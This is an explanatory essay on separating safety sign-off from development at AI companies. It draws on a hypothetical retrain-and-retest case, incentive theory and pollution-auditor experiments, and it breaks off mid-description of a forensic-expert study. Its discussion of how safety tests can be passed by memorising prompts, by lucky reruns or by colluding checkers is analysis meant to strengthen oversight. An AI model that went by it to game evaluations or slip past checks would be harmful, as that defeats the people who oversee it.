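# Who approves AI safety claims: separating sign-off from development in AI companies

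## Building, checking and approving: the roles and the terms

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide, several times in the life of each model, whether it is safe enough to take further. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own employees, and another before its release. Each decision rests on a statement about risk that somebody makes, somebody tests and somebody accepts. Separating sign-off from development means giving those jobs to different people, who answer to different managers. People in spaceflight and banking have argued for decades about how far to separate these jobs. AI companies took up the question recently and still write most of their own rules.

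A hypothetical case helps distinguish the roles. A company plans to release a model at the end of the month. Its evaluation team gives the model 200 prompts, each asking for help with something dangerous, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The model gives real help on 12, but company policy allows only 2. The team that trained the model takes the list of prompts, retrains the model and runs the same 200 prompts again. It counts 1 failure and reports a pass. The training team's own manager, whom the company judges on shipping on time, reads the report and approves release a week before the launch date.

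Nobody in this story lies, and the model may well be safe. But one team did three of the four jobs (building the model, repairing it and checking the repair), and its manager did the fourth, approving the release. It is normal and sensible for one team to build and repair a model, since the people who trained it usually know best how to change it. It is troubling that the builders also checked their own repair, and that their manager, who stood to lose by refusing, approved the release. The evaluation team that found the fault had no part in deciding whether it was gone. The builders tested the repair on 200 prompts they had already seen, so nobody can tell whether the model became safer or only learned those prompts. A *held-out test*, one that the builders have not seen and could not tune the repair to, would have helped to distinguish the two.

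### Safety claims and the documents that contain them

A *safety claim* is a statement that a model or safeguard meets a stated safety bar. It must be specific enough that a test could show it to be false, such as "After retraining, the model gives dangerous help on at most 1 in 100 prompts of this kind." "The model is safe" is too vague. The builders in the invented case had evidence only that the model gave dangerous help on 1 of the 200 prompts tested. A *checker*, the person or team that tests a safety claim, would want to examine whether that result holds for other prompts of the same kind.

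Outsiders mostly see safety claims in a *system card*, a document a company publishes with a model to report what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. System cards are also one way for the people who build a model to report its risks to the company's board, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022).

A *safety case* is more demanding than a system card. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so the developer should be able to explain why the system is safe enough for either. A company can fill a system card with test results and leave readers to draw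 the conclusion, but in a safety case it has to state the conclusion and connect each piece of evidence to it. The builders in the invented example would have had to explain in writing why passing on familiar prompts is evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar ones, and readers could then have challenged that explanation.

AI companies have only begun to work this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

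### Sign-off, reporting lines and stop authority

Neither document establishes who may accept the claim. That person or body is the *approver*, and *sign-off* is the approver's recorded decision to accept a safety claim and let training, internal use or release go ahead. Without a record, a company can hold many meetings about a model and afterwards be unable to identify who approved it or what evidence they had seen. Words such as "review" and "oversight" can obscure who the approver is. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. That sentence does not specify who makes the decision.

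A *reporting line* is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, budget, pay and promotion. It may differ from the chain of people who receive that person's findings. For example, a tester may send every result to the board while the head of the product being tested sets the tester's salary.

*Stop authority* is the power to halt or delay work without the builder's consent. Many checkers lack it. The evaluation team in the invented case could have written an alarmed memo, but the release would still have gone ahead. OpenAI's September guidelines would give more people this power over training runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior leaders would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. They would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A run would also pause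 automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

Under that arrangement, a builder can be one of the approvers but can't secure approval alone, because any other approver can block it by refusing. The protection this gives depends on how freely the others can refuse, and so on how independent they are.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who check critical software have had to define "independent". The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes three kinds of independence and calls it the most misunderstood feature of such checking. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, uses the same three kinds today, and a Malaysian government handbook from JDN ties them to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification.

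*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tests and tools. The committee still wanted checkers who knew the system or could learn it fast. It also accepted that teams must sometimes share a tool that would cost too much to build twice. The checkers should then test the shared tool itself, so that a flaw in it does not hide the same error from both teams. The 200 prompts in the invented case were a shared tool, and nobody asked whether they could still detect the fault once the builders had seen them.

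*Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation from the developers. Within the overall schedule, the checkers decide what to examine, which methods to use, what order to work in and which problems to pursue. The committee added that checkers work best when they report their findings to the developers and senior management at the same time. Developers who hear first have time to persuade the checkers to soften or drop a finding before anyone else learns of it.

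*Financial independence* means that someone outside the organisation that builds the system controls the budget for checking it. Otherwise, a project that runs over budget can spend the money meant for its own inspection, or the checkers may be less strict because they fear losing that money.

A checker can have one of these without the others. When the committee wrote, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the director of the centre. But it was not financially independent, because part of its money for checking software came from the programme's office. Outside assessors at AI companies can have a different mix. Apollo Research, one of four organisations whose staff OpenAI let in as assessors in November 2026, has its own managers, but it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation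 with an employee the company has not pre-approved, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The National Research Council committee also described four working arrangements, from the most to the least independent:

| Arrangement | Where the checkers sit | Independence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Outside the builder's company, reporting to a part of the customer's organisation that does not develop the software | Technical, managerial and financial |
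| Modified | In a separate company, but with direction and money from the same organisation that directs the builders | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | In the builder's company, under a different level of management | Some technical and managerial, subject to company culture and commercial pressure |
| Embedded | Beside the builders, under the same management | Strictly none; everything depends on the checkers' own diligence and integrity |

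The US Navy used the classical arrangement for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. AI companies cannot easily copy this. The Navy was the customer, it would have suffered from a failure, and it paid for the check. A company that trains a model for general release has no single customer in that position, so the board, a regulator or an outside assessor has to stand in. (The word "embedded" is a trap here. In the committee's sense it means colleagues of the builders; an *embedded assessor* at an AI company is an outsider who works inside for a period with access to non-public material.)

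The recheck in the invented case falls below the bottom row because no separate checker took part. Each kind of independence would have fixed a different problem. Fresh prompts from the evaluation team would have fixed the memorised test but not changed the manager's incentives. An approver outside the product's reporting line would have removed the launch pressure, but might still have accepted a worthless pass in good faith.

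### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide these duties using the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised in 2020. Schuett worked out how an AI company could apply it.

The first line does the work and is responsible for its risks. In an AI company, it consists of the research leads and product managers in charge of a model, and above them the executive responsible for research or products. The second line advises the first and challenges it. Schuett would give this duty mainly to the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. OpenAI's SAG also comes close to this role. OpenAI (2025) described it as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. The third line is *internal audit*, the company's own audit staff, who examine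 the work of both other lines and report to the board. An internal auditor might check twenty past sign-offs to see whether anyone reran the tests that company policy required.

In this model, the builders and their challengers both belong to management, and only the auditors are independent of it. Companies may even combine the first two lines, as Chartered IIA's *Explained* points out, because the 2020 version prescribes roles but leaves the structure open. A company could therefore adopt the model and still have its safety reviewers report to the executive who wants to ship. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so Schuett argues that they need the third line as an ally inside the company.

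Schuett cites critics of the model who say that the challengers are often too close to the people who profit from risk, lack the skill to contest them, and see only what the builders choose to show. Several layers of control can also leave everyone assuming that somebody else has checked. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, even though 75 per cent of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal auditors said that their organisations followed it. In 2022 he also found no public sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it. The model is useful for describing duties, but little evidence supports it. In its terms, the invented recheck took place entirely in the first line.

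### Separation or integration

People who agree on these terms still disagree about where safety staff should sit in an organisation. One side worries that working beside developers will impair their judgement. NASA says developers may have conflicts of interest or unintended biases when they assess their own work. The National Research Council committee thought that a change of job title would not fix this, because checkers who work beside the builders feel peer pressure and risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions".

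Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, applied the worry to OpenAI as it then stood. The company's leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board depended on the SAG and the team beneath it to learn about dangerous capabilities. To restrain the chief executive, the board therefore needed information from groups that the chief executive controlled. Caputo proposed protections like those of the US Federal Reserve: the board would ratify appointments, leaders could not freely dismiss safety reviewers, and a separate fund would pay for their work. He acknowledged that these protections would add friction and use money that the company could have spent on delivering the benefits of AI. His argument relies on an analogy with government agencies, and he offered no measurements from companies.

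Opponents of separation fear that separate staff will know too little and learn it too late. The US Air Force told the National Research Council committee that independent checkers had caught errors everyone else would have missed, and that their presence made developers more careful. It also reported that the further the checkers were from daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. The committee thought the most valuable part of checking was the exchange between checkers and developers. Delays in reporting findings matter more when development is fast. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, cited a faster pace of training and shorter release cycles when the company moved its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026. He said that safety work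 should have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions.

Some of this conflict disappears if checkers can work alongside developers without reporting to the same manager. Even in the classical arrangement, the most separate of the four, checkers typically worked closely with developers but reported to someone else. A company could seat its safety staff among the builders from the first day and have a different executive set their pay. The rest of the conflict is harder to remove. People who share a room for months come to share assumptions, whoever pays them, and people outside a manager's team may miss the casual conversations in which the real decisions are made. In the invented case, a safety researcher on the training team could have heard in the first week that the builders meant to retrain on the failed prompts, and could have objected while the plan was still easy to change.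 But she would have had to raise the objection with the manager responsible for the launch date.

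## What theory predicts when the builder grades the fix

Builders who test their own fixes can report a false pass without lying or skipping steps. Test results vary by chance, and builders who choose which result to send to the approver will tend to send a lucky one.

### Lucky passes and familiar prompts

Suppose a company allows at most 5 failures in 100 fresh prompts, and its AI model fails on 10 per cent of all such prompts. The builders apply a fix that does nothing. The retest will show 10 failures on average, but some sets of 100 prompts are easier than others, so about 5.8 per cent of the time the count will be 5 or lower and the useless fix will pass.

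Builders rarely stop at one attempt. They vary the training examples or the length of the retraining, test each variant and keep the one with the best score. Call the chance that one useless variant passes q. That variant fails with probability 1 − q, all k variants fail with probability (1 − q)^k, and so the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 5.8 per cent, builders who test five useless variants have about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to report. That chance rises to about 45 per cent with ten variants and more than 50 per cent with twelve. The builders may sincerely believe that the winning variant works, since keeping the version that scores best is ordinary engineering practice.

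The formula holds only if the results are independent, so that one variant passing makes another no more likely to pass. Testing each variant on fresh prompts comes close to this. If the builders reuse the same 100 prompts and the variants barely differ, the scores rise and fall together, and ten identical variants are no more likely to produce a pass than one. Real variants usually fall between these two cases, so 45 per cent is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

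A checker who knows the number of attempts can correct for it. Lowering the limit from 5 failures to 3 would cut the chance that any of five useless variants passes to about 4 per cent. But it would also reject more good work, since a real fix with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would pass a single test 65 per cent of the time instead of 92 per cent. It is better to let the builders choose their best variant and have someone else test it on 100 new prompts. A useless fix survives both stages only about 1.5 per cent of the time, and the real fix still has a 92 per cent chance of passing the second test. This works if the second test happens only once. If the builders can return with another variant after every refusal, each return gives a useless fix another chance to pass.

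A bigger test also reduces the role of luck. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 50 failures, the chance that any of ten useless variants passes is below one in a million. But a bigger test doesn't help if the builders retrained the AI model on the test prompts, as they did in the invented case. In the extreme case, the model refuses all 1,000 known prompts every time the test is repeated, but still gives dangerous help on 10 per cent of untested prompts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a similar case in which a South Carolina teacher in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

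A held-out test solves this, but only while its prompts stay secret. Once the builders learn which prompts the AI model failed, those prompts are no longer held out, and the builders can learn something even from a bare "fail" if they can take the test twenty times. So somebody else has to keep the prompts and count the attempts. This kind of independence is easy to arrange. A colleague at the next desk could do the job, provided that the builders' manager could not order her to hand over the prompts.

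### The price of delay and the price of harm

Better tests improve the approver's estimate of the risk, but an approver with a perfect estimate can still decide badly. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing an AI model now carries a 2 per cent chance of $1 billion in harm, and that a delay costing $10 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is $20 million, twice the cost of the delay, so delaying is the better choice. But the manager in charge of the launch loses $100,000 if she is late and $1 million, in pay and prospects, if the harm occurs. Her expected loss from releasing now is 2 per cent of $1 million, or $20,000, a fifth of what she would lose by delaying, so she releases the model.

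A checker who suffers if harm occurs and loses nothing if the launch slips would block the release, and in this case he would be right. But he would also block it if the risk were 1 in 100,000, when the expected harm would be $10,000 and the delay would still cost $10 million.

Dividing a person's loss from delay by their loss from harm gives the level of risk above which they will hold the release:

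| Who bears the losses | Loss from delay | Loss if harm occurs | Holds the release above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and public together | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Launch manager | $100,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| Checker with no stake in the date | Nothing | Any amount | 0% |

The manager ships what she ought to hold when the chance of harm is between 1 and 10 per cent. The company could correct this by cutting her loss from lateness to $10,000 or by raising her loss from harm to $10 million, though few managers could pay that much. The gap is probably wider than the one in the table, because harm can surface after a manager has changed jobs. If she expects to escape blame half the time, her threshold doubles to 20 per cent.

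The example assumes that waiting removes the whole risk. If a delay that also costs $10 million lowers the risk only from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, it avoids $5 million of expected harm, and the company should ship. A checker who asks for more time therefore needs to explain how much the delay would reduce the risk.

### Rewarding what an employer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed why cutting the manager's loss from lateness can be the best way to run a business. They studied an employee who divides attention between tasks that the employer can measure and tasks that it can't. Pay is w = ax + b, where x is the measured result, a is the bonus rate and b is a fixed salary. The employee doesn't mind working, up to a point, and on a flat salary will split that effort however the employer asks. Any positive bonus rate pays extra only for time spent on the measured task, so the employee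 moves all their attention to it.

If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus rate is zero. This holds even for an employee who is indifferent to risk, so the usual explanation for flat salaries, that workers dislike uncertain pay, isn't needed. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the owner, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a builder who hurries can't quietly sacrifice it. An AI company is more like the homeowner, because it can easily see whether a launch is on time but has no comparable way to tell how carefully someone looked for dangerous behaviour.

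The other remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered how to divide many small tasks between two identical employees. In their solution, each task belongs to only one employee. One takes the tasks that are easiest to measure and gets strong incentives, while the other takes the hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter workload. This supports having separate checkers on steady salaries, even if they are no more talented or honest than the builders.

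The theory also assumes that tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom admitted that it "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", because a worker can often trade care for speed within a single task. An AI company can give the final test to someone else, but its developers still have to take care as they build. An engineer who chooses training data under deadline routinely makes safety decisions, and a later checker sees only some of their effects. The theory therefore implies that a company should reduce large bonuses for launch dates as well as hire excellent checkers.

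### Favours between checkers and builders

A separate checker on a fixed salary has no reason to lie unless the builder can offer one. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, worked out what happens in that case. In his three-level hierarchy, a supervisor observes a worker and reports to the principal at the top. In his example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor takes a sample of fixed size, counts the faulty ones and may report a lower number to the principal. A safety test follows the same steps, with prompts in place of parts.

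If the principal can see every reward that passes between the supervisor and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest. He gains nothing by misstating the fault count, so he reports it truthfully, and the principal can reward the worker for good parts. This fails when rewards can be hidden, because the worker gains from a low fault count and can share that gain with the supervisor for reporting one. In Tirole's extreme case, where the principal observes nothing about quality except the report, the principal cannot get the true count by paying the supervisor and would do as well without one.

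Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be non-monetary rather than bribes. In an AI company they might include a good word at promotion time, help with a stalled project or a pleasant working week. No court will enforce such bargains, so they depend on people who expect to deal with one another again. Tirole concluded that long working relationships have a drawback, and he saw consulting firms and corps of civil servants who move between posts as institutions that limit it. His evidence was suggestive at best. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French public organisations mostly took their workers' side and told their superiors little.

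The bleak result depends on the principal having no other evidence. If something correlated with true quality emerges later, the principal can tie the supervisor's pay to it. For an AI company, this could be the failure rate after release or a second tester's result on held-out prompts. A favourable report is worth less to the builder if a second count may contradict it. But comparing counts won't expose a checker who never looked hard. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's theory to cases where the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In a safety test, the equivalent would be a checker who agrees to leave out the prompts likely to expose failures.

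### Approvers who depend on the builder's account

Even an honest and separate approver may have little effect on the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In this theory, a boss and a subordinate each spend effort to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The boss picks her own favourite if she is informed, but otherwise accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing without information could be much worse.

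The boss becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The boss gains B from her best project, and c, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite project serves her. Her expected gain, before subtracting anything for her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)ecB. If an approver with formal authority over every release has a 20 per cent chance of understanding the options and the builders have a 90 per cent chance, she decides for herself in 20 per cent of cases and signs the builders' proposal in 72 per cent. In the other 8 per cent, nobody knows enough to propose anything.

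Some ordinary features of companies make this worse. A boss with many subordinates learns less about each. A boss whose product will soon be obsolete investigates briefly and signs sooner, or signs without checking if she trusts the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept what they are given if they get involved only once the document is finished. A safety committee that first hears about a release in launch week is in the same position.

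Aghion and Tirole found that a firm does best when its bosses are overloaded, since a busy boss interferes less and her subordinates show more initiative. That makes sense for a company looking for profitable projects, but not for safety approval, because the basic theory assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. Under that assumption, it is reasonable for her to approve the project without being informed. In a footnote, they consider what happens if one of the serious projects would cost her money. She can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows evidence that rules out the harmful project, so her formal authority is useful even if she has learned nothing herself.

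In a safety case, the default answer is also no, and the builder must supply evidence to change it. The footnote, however, requires the evidence to be "hard", meaning that the approver can verify it immediately and at no cost. An outside tester's result on held-out prompts comes fairly close to that standard, but a builder's assurance that the fix will carry over to other prompts does not. An approver who accepts that assurance is in practice letting the builder decide.

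### Opposed advocates and agreeable subordinates

An approver who can't investigate alone needs people to do it for her. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed in *Advocates* that two partisans, one arguing each side, can cost less and be more thorough than one neutral investigator who looks at both. This holds if the employer can't observe effort and can reward people only according to the decision that follows.

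In a hypothetical example, an approver can hold an AI model back, release it to a few customers or release it to everyone. She holds it back if she sees only evidence of danger, releases it to everyone if she sees only evidence of large benefits, and chooses the limited release if she sees both or neither. Each search for evidence takes an investigator $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

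The neutral investigator earns a reward whenever the evidence moves the decision away from the limited release. One search does this 30 per cent of the time, and two searches do it 42 per cent of the time, because the findings cancel out when both succeed. Since the second search adds only 12 points, the reward has to be about $83,000 to make it worthwhile, and the company can expect to pay $35,000 in total. With two advocates, one for holding and one for full release, each earns a reward when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21 per cent of the time. A reward of about $48,000 is enough for each, and the company can expect to pay $20,000 in total. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

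The checker who blocks at any positive risk would be a terrible approver, but he may be a very good advocate as long as someone who bears both kinds of loss makes the decision. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, found that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, so recruiting people who already hold strong views may save money. Many people who choose to work on AI safety would presumably search for dangers without a bonus.

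Advocates also need their evidence to be able to change the decision. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) examined a decision-maker who can't pay her two advisers, both of whom care about the outcome. Her best rule makes the decision "exceedingly sensitive" to what they jointly report. She sometimes overreacts to the evidence because doing so gives them a reason to gather it. Safety staff who have watched several launches go ahead over their objections have less reason to run the next difficult test.

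Opposed advocacy works only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and inside an AI company they often won't be. The builders hold the training records, know which variants they discarded and can choose which results to mention. An advocate who sees only the evidence the builders selected can't do much to challenge their claims. So opposed advocacy seems to require a right of access to the builders' records, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

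Rewarding agreement causes a different problem. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast described a manager who can't tell whether a subordinate worked hard, so she compares his findings with her own impression. Both should usually be close to the truth if he did the work. But a subordinate who can guess her opinion will move his report towards it. If she expects a failure rate of 3 per cent and he finds 10 per cent, reporting 7 per cent makes him look more competent but gives her a figure that partly reflects her own guess. Larger rewards increase both effort and this distortion, so a firm may prefer weaker incentives in order to get more honest reports.

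Moving the tester to a different boss doesn't necessarily solve this. If the head of safety is known for expecting the worst, the same tester has a reason to report 13 per cent. It helps to judge testers against something other than the boss's opinion. For example, a company could plant a few known faults in a practice model and see which testers find them.

### What separation costs in the same theories

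So far these theories mostly favour taking the final check away from the builder. With different assumptions, several of them point the other way.

The basic result in Holmstrom and Milgrom assumes that time spent on care always reduces output. Their more general formula also covers cases where work on one task makes the other easier. In those cases, rewarding the measured task does less damage and can even help. This may describe much safety work. An engineer who has spent a month shaping an AI model's behaviour knows where it is fragile, and can write a good test in an afternoon that would take an outsider weeks. If the company gives all testing to a separate team, it either pays for both teams to gain the same understanding or leaves the separate team to test without it.

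Builders may also stop sharing information with the approver. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate can share early information that makes it easier for the boss to investigate, but a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. He shares only if he expects more from her informed choice than from his own chance of getting his way. Suppose the builders have an 80 per cent chance of knowing enough to make their own proposal. They keep quiet if the boss's informed choice would give them 30 per cent of what they want on average, but talk if it would give them 90 per cent. So an approver who cares only about safety, and whom the builders see as an opponent, may hear less than one who shares some of their aims. Aghion and Tirole found that when the two sides' aims are far apart, subordinates communicate more if they have the right to decide themselves, since nobody can then use the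 information to overrule them.

Adding more checkers doesn't reliably make up for this silence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied several informants who report to one decision-maker. When disclosing verifiable evidence is burdensome, each informant may disclose less because others might speak, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with more informants. When concealing or falsifying evidence is burdensome instead, informants tend to reveal more as others do. A company that adds a second review team should therefore first check how hard it is to report a concern. If reporting takes a form, a meeting and some awkwardness with colleagues, each team may leave it to the other.

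Oversight can discourage useful work too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate's reward for searching shrinks in proportion to the chance that the boss will make her own choice. If that chance rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the reward halves. They contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and more checking makes people behave better. Safety work includes both kinds. Testing an AI model against a written limit is monitoring, and closer checking should improve it. Inventing a safeguard, or searching for a danger nobody has yet described, depends on initiative, which a distant reviewer with a veto may well discourage.

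Delay is the most familiar objection, and it applies to both arrangements. OpenAI's Mark Chen gave shorter release cycles as a reason for moving safety staff closer to research. The theory partly supports him, because an approver who starts late and has little time will mostly approve what she is given. But she can start early without joining the builders' reporting line.

### When each arrangement does better

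A checker prevents harm only by noticing a fault and then reporting it, so the two chances multiply. Suppose a checker inside the building team learns of 90 per cent of dangerous faults and, under pressure from the launch manager, reports half of them. That catches 45 per cent. A separate checker learns of only 60 per cent but reports 95 per cent of those, which catches 57 per cent. Separation therefore catches more faults, as long as the separate checker learns of at least about 47 per cent. In the earlier example, with its 2 per cent chance of $1 billion in harm, the extra 12 percentage points are worth about $2.4 million. If the delay caused by separation cost more than that, the company would do better to keep the checker inside. These figures are invented, and no company is likely to know its own. But the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about how many faults a separate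 checker would fail to notice and how many an inside checker would notice but not report.

Separate sign-off should do better than sign-off by the builders when the company wrote the safety bar before the test and the approver can verify the evidence without the builders' cooperation. Its advantage grows when the rewards for launching are large and the possible harm is many times the loss from waiting. The final retest of a fix usually meets the first two conditions. The checker runs new prompts, counts the failures and compares the count with a limit, which takes little inside knowledge.

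Integration should work better than separation early on, while people are still working out what could go wrong. Nobody has a standard to test against yet, much of the relevant knowledge passes in conversation, and findings are easy to act on because the design can still change. The advantage weakens as the launch date approaches and the same colleagues gain a stake in the findings.

A company can therefore use both arrangements on the same AI model, with safety staff among the builders during development and a different person for the last test and the approval. Someone who helped design the fix knows which prompts the builders used and probably wants it to work, so she is a bad choice for final checker but can still inform whoever does the job. Rotating people between the two roles spreads knowledge and interrupts the long relationships that worried Tirole, but each move loses some expertise.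 These measures would help little at a start-up of thirty people whose shares all depend on one launch, because a new reporting line would leave everyone's stake unchanged. The separate approver would have to come from outside the company.

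## Experiments on checkers who depend on those they check

An outside checker owns no shares that would gain from a launch, but she may still need the company's business. Tirole's theory predicts that she will slant her report if the builder can reward her in ways the approver can't see. The best test of a similar problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed that arrangement for about half of 473 plants and followed the results for two years.

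### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly audit for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to both the plant and the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

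Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants under these rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports.

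The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233 to new ones, randomly assigning an auditor to each. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

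Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported suspended particles, a form of air pollution, above the legal limit at only 7 per cent of those plants, while the colleges found them above it at 59 per cent. The auditors had also placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The colleges found 19 per cent in that range.

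Across all the pollutants, about 85 per cent of the auditors' readings met the limits but 56 per cent of the repeat readings did, a gap of 29 false passes in every 100 readings. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

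About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). A few extreme readings account for part of that difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

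The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this pattern. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power less than 10 per cent of the time. When a plant emitted more than ten times the limit, the regulator took one of these steps more than 70 per cent of the time. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

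This experiment can't show which change produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. Repeat readings are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Without repeat readings, a higher fee could become extra profit or go back to the plant as a kickback. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

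There are hints that the accuracy bonuses and the repeat readings may each have improved reporting. Pollution reported under the new rules had been falling, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Auditors who had recently faced a repeat reading also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules. Neither comparison was randomised, so an AI company that copied only one part of the package could not count on an improvement close to 80 per cent.

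Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warned that the effects might fade beyond two years if, for example, the people taking the repeat readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Sincere judgements that favour the client

The Gujarat auditors reported readings they never took, so they could hardly have believed them. A checker who does all the work may still favor whoever hired her, and if she doesn't notice her bias, bonuses for accuracy may not help.

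Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases that accounting rules did not settle. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the second group 21 per cent. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 100.

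The eight-point gap is modest, but it appeared under conditions that should have kept it small. There was no real client or fee, and nobody had to defend an answer. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had also recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about their own reputations. However, the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, and the role might matter less where the rules give a clear answer.

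In a second experiment, 112 people played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. Agents commented publicly on its value and then gave the experimenters a private estimate. They earned an extra $3 if the private estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The private estimates were still biased, and Moore and colleagues concluded that the agents believed their own partisan figures. But $3 is a small reward, and a larger one might have made people think harder.

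In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested experts who thought the work was real. They offered 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders, and in exchange the experts agreed to do paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The 108 experts who took part scored the same offenders' files with two standard risk instruments. The researchers had led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others to believe that the defence had.

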